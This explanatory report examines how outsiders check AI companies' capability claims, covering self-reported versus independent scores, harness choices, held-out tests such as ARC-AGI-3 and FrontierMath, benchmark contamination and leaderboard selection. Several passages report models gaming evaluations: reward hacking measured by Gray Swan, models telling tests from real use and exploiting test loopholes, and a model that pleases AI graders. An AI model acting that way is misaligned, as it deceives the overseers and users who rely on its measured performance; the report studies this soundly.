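# Is the AI race transparent? How claims about AI capability are checked, and why weapons are harder to judge from outside

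## What would it mean for the AI race to be transparent?

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code and can then hold a conversation, write software or work through a mathematical problem. The best-known competitors in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those in China include Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. A *capability* is anything a system can do when given the task, such as finding a security flaw in a web browser. All of these companies make *capability claims*, which are public statements that a system has a capability or has more of it than rival systems. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims, usually without having watched the work behind them.

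A race is transparent to an observer to the extent that the observer can find out how the competitors stand without taking their word for it. So transparency depends on who is looking and what they want to know. A law office choosing a chatbot wants to know how good the products on sale are. A security agency may care more about the best model a firm is using internally, which can be months ahead of its products. A rival planning its next two years would like to know the firm's overall position, including how much computing power it has under contract, who works there, and which training methods it has discovered and kept secret. Outsiders can sometimes find out a lot about the products but very little about the internal models and the firms' overall positions.

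### The three objects in November 2026

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reported all three together. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on an index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI had an unreleased model that was ahead of anything it sold. Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, compared with about $750 billion for OpenAI.

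Outsiders can check the tie by buying access to both models and rerunning the tests. They know about the unreleased model mostly from one chart, which OpenAI's chief scientist chose to publish in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It shows the company's own measurements of log-perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Parekh read about 0.76 off the chart for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best OpenAI model on sale, and about 0.73 for the internal one. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, in Hindustan Times, reported that OpenAI took the measurements on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, and that no other lab's figures are available. Even if they were, they would be hard to compare. Firms split text into pieces differently and train on different data, and Mowshowitz pointed out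 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that both change the score. Pachocki conceded that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

Outsiders can see only part of a firm's position in the AI race. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it blacked out the total of its computing commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported. Working from an earlier confidential version, Reuters had estimated the total at no less than $518 billion over a decade. MarketWatch added up the known deals and got as much as $807 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gave $900.9 billion, plus another $150 to $175 billion without fixed dollar amounts. It evidently drew on a later version, since it cites an assumed share price that the October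 cover left blank. These figures count somewhat different things, so the spread overstates the confusion. Still, for about a month a careful reader could be wrong by several hundred billion dollars about one of the most basic facts of the race.

### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. MMLU, a benchmark whose scores developers quoted for years, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects.

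A test score depends on the *harness* as well as the model. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including the prompts, the tools it may use, its memory and the number of retries. Chan's July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives a small example. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, with a prompt that led it to reason in steps. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the plainer method that OpenAI had used for the competing models in the same comparison.

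That 88.7% is also a *self-reported score*, meaning that the developer of the tested system published it. A more recent example is Anthropic's 69.9% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) advises readers to treat all such vendor figures as claims. An *independent score* comes from someone other than the developer, using a stated set-up. One example is Fable 5.2's 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* calls the scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Epoch AI also publishes an independent index, which covers 264 models and is fitted to results on 59 benchmarks. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes the other results from outside leaderboards.

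A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. There can be several at once, because models are good at different things. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee showed that when GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the Epoch index with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, Fable was ahead on the software engineering part, by 167 to 164.

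An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run on their own machines. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is an example. Most flagship products are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model. All eight models in TecAdmin's table of November releases, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, were closed. An *internal model* is one that its developer uses but the public cannot. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and did not plan to release it for months.

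The *release lag* is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. This is only a rough measure of the lag, since nobody outside OpenAI knows when employees began using the model.

### Who is looking, and what they can see

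Customers can see the products well. Chan advises them to keep a standard set of problems that current models fail on and to test every new release on it. Organisations do the same on a larger scale. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own offices. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that topped its index. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks with 14 specialised partners, in fields from chip design to law. Nine days after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but called it bad at software engineering.

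Some models on sale are not available to everyone, though. Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5.2 in a second version, Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. An ordinary subscriber who tests Fable 5.2 on a hacking task learns something about its safeguards but little about what the underlying model can do.

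Rival firms can do whatever customers can, and they have the staff to do it thoroughly. They can also train their own models on a competitor's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thought these likely included other AI labs distilling its models. That share of the $33 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year would be about $1.7 to $2.3 billion, but how much of it rivals paid is unknown.

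Investors get the best view of a firm's position, at least once the firm sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. The filing also showed that the company took in $6.6 million of revenue per employee over twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core of the business plan as having AI systems build better AI systems. The company supplied these numbers itself, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. OpenAI had made no such public filing by late November, so investors could not compare the two firms on equal terms.

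Governments have some access that nobody else has. The UK's state-run AI Security Institute tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Developers also owe regulators non-public reports on internal use under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls it unclear which specific information firms should disclose about the models they use for privileged tasks inside the lab, and proposes a list. Bengio, who chaired the second *International AI Safety Report*, and his co-writers warn that testing before release has become harder to do reliably because models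 more often distinguish tests from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that models also exploit loopholes in the tests.

The public sees the products, the leaderboards and the press releases. It learns about internal models and firms' positions in the race from what companies publish, what reporters find out and what employees leak.

For outsiders, an internal AI model is more like a missile than like a public chatbot. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, ask a rival's chatbot the same afternoon, and publish both sets of answers. Only the government that owns a missile can fire it, each test uses up a missile, and the full results normally stay with people who hold a security clearance. An internal model can easily be run again, but only by one organisation, and everyone else learns the results only if that organisation decides to share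 them.

### Two views of the race

People who follow the industry disagree about how much all this hides. Some think the race is about as open as a commercial contest could be. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever". They argue that when a lab makes an advance, trains an impressive model on it and sells it widely, the other labs work out what it did, copy it and catch up. They reran most of the benchmark scores and found that open-weight models have needed about half as long to catch up in each new period of the technology, most recently around five or six months. The general press gives a similar account with less measurement. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) compared the changes of leader to musical chairs, and Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* counted the lead in weeks. Cloutier and colleagues accept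 that firms hold models back before release, but answer that this is nothing new. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it released Fable 114 days later, compared with a wait of 218 days for GPT-4.

Others think the public contest matters less than the hidden one. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that the most capable systems are inside private labs, that firms have strong reasons to keep a model that speeds up their own research away from competitors, and that policymakers are "flying blind". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) goes further, saying that companies may come to use their most advanced systems only in-house, for as long as those systems are in service. On this view, a leaderboard ranks public models accurately but leaves out the most capable systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts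 AI developers with drug makers, who must send American regulators detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, whereas outsiders learn of an internal AI model only when its developer chooses.

The first camp is largely describing the products and the second the internal models, though they also disagree about whether the products are a good guide to the internal models. Researchers are divided on what labs will do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also named pressures toward openness, including the need to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting. One described a middle course, in which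 a lab never sells its large model but uses it to teach the cheaper models that it does sell. A rival who tested those products would be measuring only the cheaper models.

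## How is a claim about a released AI model checked?

Outsiders mostly check a company's claims about a released model using four kinds of evidence: the developer's own score, a rerun of a public benchmark, the result of a test whose owner keeps the questions secret, and an evaluation by a government institute or a self-funded evaluator. The developer usually has less control over each kind than over the one before it, so the evidence generally gets stronger. The order is rough, because a careful rerun of a public test can be better evidence than a badly made secret test, and an institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

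### The developer's own score

The developer runs and pays for this test. It also chooses the benchmark, the harness, the model version, the number of attempts and which results to publish. Many of these scores are right, and developers know that customers may repeat the test. But a reader who has only the score can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or chose a flattering set-up.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed unusually clearly how much these numbers can change. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Fortune had compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI changed five figures after publishing them. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on a set of hard mathematics problems went from 87.8%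 to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI also doubled the score of its own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking test, using a reasoning setting it does not sell.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered the more innocent explanation that the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic, which fits Chen's account better, though The Next Web thought most favoured OpenAI. OpenAI could have settled much of this by following the norm Chen proposed and saying what it had changed and why.

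For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. They looked for the basic details needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers reported none of these details, and the outsiders reported only 16.6% of them.

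In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information that the developer had released with each claim. Chaudhury judged the claims with a six-field rubric for whether an outsider could reproduce them. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had described the test procedure incompletely, or outsiders had no access to the context in which the developer ran the test.

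Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. With only 61 claims, chance alone could have moved the result to anywhere between about 13% and 33%, even if those claims were a fair sample of what developers say. The audit also measures documentation, so a claim that nobody can verify from the published material may still be true, and an outsider may be able to test it by buying access to the model.

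Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* found somewhat better support in a larger set of 412 claims about safety, testing and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different scales, and the HELM reports come from outside evaluators, so the gap between 21% and 38.1% is weak evidence about whether developers are improving.

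### Reruns on public questions

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark by paying for the model's answers. Academics, large customers, research organisations such as Epoch AI and benchmarking firms such as Artificial Analysis all do this. In these reruns, the developer doesn't choose the harness or which scores are published, but it still runs the servers that produce the answers. Because the questions are public, it may also have trained the model on them, which a rerun does not detect.

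Rerunning a test catches plain errors, prompts that inflate the score, and scores from an unreleased version of the model. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an internal build. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

Sam Donahue, a fellow of the research programme SPAR, tried to measure how much higher developers' scores generally are than outsiders'. SPAR's project website, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), gives his results and refers readers to a paper for the full audit of the method. He used collections of scores from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and LLM Stats, a site that gathers scores reported by developers. The same model often has different names in different collections, so he had a language model match the names and repeat the uncertain matches three times. He then checked that the two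 scores in each pair came from the same version of the model and the benchmark, and from similar testing methods.

This left 194 pairs. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). Donahue found no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese firms, although the site's front page gives a p-value of 0.29 and Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13. The data therefore give no good reason to distrust Chinese firms' scores more than American ones, but a real difference could be too small to detect with 194 pairs.

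The average gap of 5.0 points doesn't justify taking five points off every company's score. In SPAR's *How We Built This*, Donahue lists 27 problems with his own method, including a bias toward the reasoning versions of models and an arbitrary rule for discarding outliers. The same page describes as "typical" a pair of scores that differ by 0.2 points. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a minority of very large gaps pulls the average up, and the site does describe the gaps as skewed in that direction.

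Epoch AI found much smaller gaps on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but a test on one model could only have detected a gap of about five points or more. The average difference is more informative. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and those were on average about one point higher than Epoch AI's.

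The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of benchmark. Testers can adjust far more on a task that takes a model hundreds of steps than on a multiple-choice question. Donahue pooled 15 benchmarks, and some of them probably gave developers more room for such adjustments.

Hardly anyone can do this kind of comparison at scale, because outsiders and developers seldom publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of nearly 50,000 combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, usually an outsider rather than the model's developer. In the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 differed by more than 5%.

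Outsiders test the best-known new models quickly. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on its index at launch, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* presented this as contradicting OpenAI's figures, which showed Astra ahead by 10% to 20% in specialised fields. Both could be accurate, because OpenAI chose benchmarks on which Astra had improved and the index also includes work on which it had not.

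Artificial Analysis's rankings also depend on its choices. By the time Google released Gemini 4 Carbon that autumn, the firm had moved to a new version of its index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported scores of 59 for the Google model, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 had been five points ahead of Astra at the start of September and was now eight behind. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, took first place with 65. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that Fable 5.2 got this score on its most expensive setting and tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

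Outside tests can show how narrow a true claim is, as they did for Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said that it was above the Chinese models "on certain aspects, including cyber". Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* cites figures from Artificial Analysis in which Large 4 had the highest score of any model on one hacking test, at 82%, but scored only 51% and 16% on the other two tests in the same group. At least five Chinese open models beat it on the general index. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on the test that Mistral led, but according to the table it had declined some tasks, so the score does not show that it lacked the ability.

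### Held-out tests

A *held-out test* uses questions the developer has not seen. The benchmark's owner runs it, which rules out the simplest ways of cheating, since a company can't train a model on questions it doesn't have.

One of the best-known test owners is the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. Its donors include AI labs whose models it tests. Its policy gives donors no access to the secret questions and no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. Three outside academics review the method, but not each result.

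The developer keeps some control even here, because the model runs on its servers and ARC Prize has to send its questions there. ARC Prize requires every company to agree not to retain the questions, but admits that some may leak over time, so it calls the set "Semi-Private". It also publishes a separate set of practice questions and compares scores on the two sets for signs that a model has learned the secret one.

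The secrecy matters because people can tune software closely to questions they have seen. Noqta, a small company that blogs about AI, described a harness that ARC Prize tested with Claude Opus 4.6. The harness's makers had built it around particular public puzzles, and the model using it scored 97.1% on one puzzle and 0% on another.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed.

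The dispute over Astra's score started with an earlier model. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's staff looked into why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After every move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and carries on. On the public practice games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

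When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort and published all twelve results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

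| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
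| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

OpenAI opened its launch post with 99.9%, the best of the six results with its own context management. The draft it had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the result among those six at maximum effort. The choice among the six hardly mattered, since the worst was 96.7%, but the choice of harness mattered far more. Astra with no extra reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points, for slightly less money.

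The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models at these games, because ARC Prize tests everyone's models with the Standard harness. The 99.9% figure is more useful to someone who plans to build a product on Astra with the settings that OpenAI recommends.

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admitted that it had printed this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in a few months. The closest equivalent to Astra's 99.9% is the 38.3% that Sol scored with OpenAI's settings, but OpenAI ran that test itself and used the practice games.

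OpenAI's staff and ARC Prize disagree about *elicitation*, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. OpenAI's staff argue that a harness that throws away the model's reasoning isn't neutral, because they trained their models to rely on that reasoning and sell them in products that keep it. ARC Prize answers that a truly general AI should manage with the minimal interface, and that companies can be compared directly only if they all use the same one. If each company brought its own harness, the ranking would partly reflect how much engineering each had put into its harness. For instance, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness Nvidia built.

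Chollet's rule forbids harnesses built to beat the benchmark and allows general settings that any customer can switch on. OpenAI's settings pass because they are documented features of its service. Live Science described the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, which is true only in the sense that a rival can't run its own model on OpenAI's service. ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, which seems right.

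ARC Prize's own procedure also has weaknesses. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so nobody can tell whether Astra really does better on the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), or whether the gap is due to chance. Its published policy also caps spending at $10,000 a run, but all twelve Astra runs cost more.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a larger claim at the launch, suggesting that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI, an AI as generally capable as a person. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends comparing what someone claims with what they tested, and then asking what evidence connects the two. The test here was a set of closed games with fixed rules. In a quotation for OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, but ARC Prize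 wrote in its own post that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

### Who owns the questions: the FrontierMath case

A held-out test's reliability depends on how independent its owner is from the developer. A well-known lesson about this came from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 and kept mostly secret.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of the benchmark's problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It emerged in the following weeks that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about the arrangement.

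Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its sponsor until around the time of the o3 announcement. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI then said publicly that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. To check later whether a model did suspiciously better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, Epoch AI set aside about 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions.

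OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test. The low score had possible explanations other than cheating, although some people took it as proof of that. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing time. Epoch AI also used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. The model OpenAI sold was also not the one it had tested in December. TechCrunch noticed that OpenAI's original chart had included a second, lower score close to Epoch AI's.

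No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the benchmark's answers. But in December 2024 outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it hadn't, and most of them believed the benchmark was independent. Epoch AI has since disclosed OpenAI's access alongside the benchmark and published scores from its own runs.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects to private benchmarks more generally, because everyone else has to trust the one organisation that controls the questions, the scoring and the admissions. It proposes PeerBench, a test modelled on university and bar exams, in which a network of reviewers writes and checks secret questions. Every model takes the exam in the same sealed environment, which logs everything, and some of the questions are retired after each round so that outsiders can inspect them. The sealed environment would be hard to arrange for the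 most important models, because most of them are closed and the questions would still have to be sent to the developer's servers.

### Government institutes and self-funded evaluators

Government institutes test models with public money. They can write their own questions and choose their tests before seeing any results, whereas a developer announcing a model picks benchmarks on which it looks good.

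The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had estimated, using benchmarks it had chosen, that it was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI used a suite it had committed to in advance, including a programming test it had built and the semi-private questions from ARC Prize's second benchmark. It then estimated each model's overall ability with the kind of statistics examiners use for university entrance tests, and put the gap at eight months.

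The newsletter Live in the Future overstated the evidence when it concluded that self-reported scores exaggerate China's position by a factor of four. DeepSeek may have reported its scores correctly but left out the tests on which it did badly. The result is also based on only one company, and CAISI, as an American government agency, is not a disinterested judge of how far ahead America is. Still, CAISI's choice of tests is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose them before it knew the results.

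Institutes can catch more if they see a model before its release, but they depend on the developer for that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing arrangements with outside evaluators and government institutes, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Google said it had worked with the US government on testing Gemini 4 Carbon before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* also reports no known case of outsiders testing a Chinese system before its release. Outside checking of those models starts when they are released, although many are open-weight, so testers don't need the developer's servers.

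An evaluator that pays for its own tests needs no permission to test a model on sale. Gray Swan, a security start-up, says that it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has business ties to the industry, including a set of safety tests it developed with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model came out worst in one of its assessments. Gray Swan also looks for behaviour that companies seldom advertise, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

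Mowshowitz, who collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in the same weeks, formed nearly the opposite impression. He warned readers about its reward hacking and thought it very good at producing whatever an AI grader would mark highly. Gray Swan's result is more systematic, since Gray Swan tested every model on the same scenarios. But 25 scenarios cover a small part of what people do with a model, and a model that is good at pleasing graders might well behave better in a test than in ordinary work. Someone could find out whether Astra does by checking a large sample of its ordinary work by hand.

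## Why can a checked score still mislead about which model is better?

An outsider can repeat a developer's test, get the same score and still be wrong about which model is better. Rerunning a test catches scores that can't be reproduced, but it does much less about faults in the test or the effects of choices the tester makes before and after running it. Some of these problems make a model look better than it is and others make it look worse, so readers can't correct for them by lowering every score a little.

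### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. A contaminated model may appear to work out an answer when it is repeating one from its training data.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected from a larger benchmark in 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it can't see. Because the projects are public, many AI developers train models on them, and the training data can include the repairs that human programmers made.

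OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff thought almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not specify. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained such a parameter around version 4.1.

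OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set, for 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the official repair, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the problem text. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini needed only a problem's ID number to recall such material.

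OpenAI had little reason to invent a finding that reflected badly on its own model, so the basic result is believable. But it did not publish how many problems each model had memorised, or how many points this added to each score. Without those figures, nobody can correct the scores for contamination and work out the true ranking, because the top-ranked model may have seen more or fewer of the answers than the second.

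### Questions that reject correct answers

The same audit found that many of the hardest problems were faulty. OpenAI took the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers look at each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set. Because OpenAI picked problems that o3 kept failing, readers can infer little from the 59.4% about the other 362.

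In 49 of the faulty problems, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one bug report was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function named "get_annotation", which the report never mentions, so a correct repair that gave the function a different name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

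If no model could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. The leading models were therefore competing over about a dozen problems, and a model could gain several more by remembering what the faulty tests required.

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later that year it audited that benchmark too, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 of them broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%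 and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks.

Some of the faults helped the models, since a test that checks too little will pass an incomplete repair. The agents found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Another 23% to 25% of the benchmark has faults that tend to fail a correct solution. A model that did exactly what the tasks asked would therefore score roughly 75% to 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. The extra points probably came from tasks where the model guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though it was rarer and milder than in the older set.

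### The best of 27 tries

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard with no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess and video-game players. The method gives each AI model a skill number and predicts that a model with skill *a* will beat one with skill *b* with probability e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). The site finds the skills that best fit all the votes and rescales them into scores of a little over 1,000.

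This works if each model's votes are a fair sample of how it performs. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had broken this condition by letting some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. They assembled data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected a random sample of votes from January to March 2025, which included 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

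Picking the best of 27 raises the score even if all 27 are equally good, because each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. If this random error follows a bell curve, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. So if the standard deviation is 10 points, the company can expect to publish a score about 20 points too high without having improved its model.

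Ten points is a realistic amount of noise. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both former candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

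LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the copies did not really differ. But a company that can publish the higher of the two scores still gains 17 points from noise.

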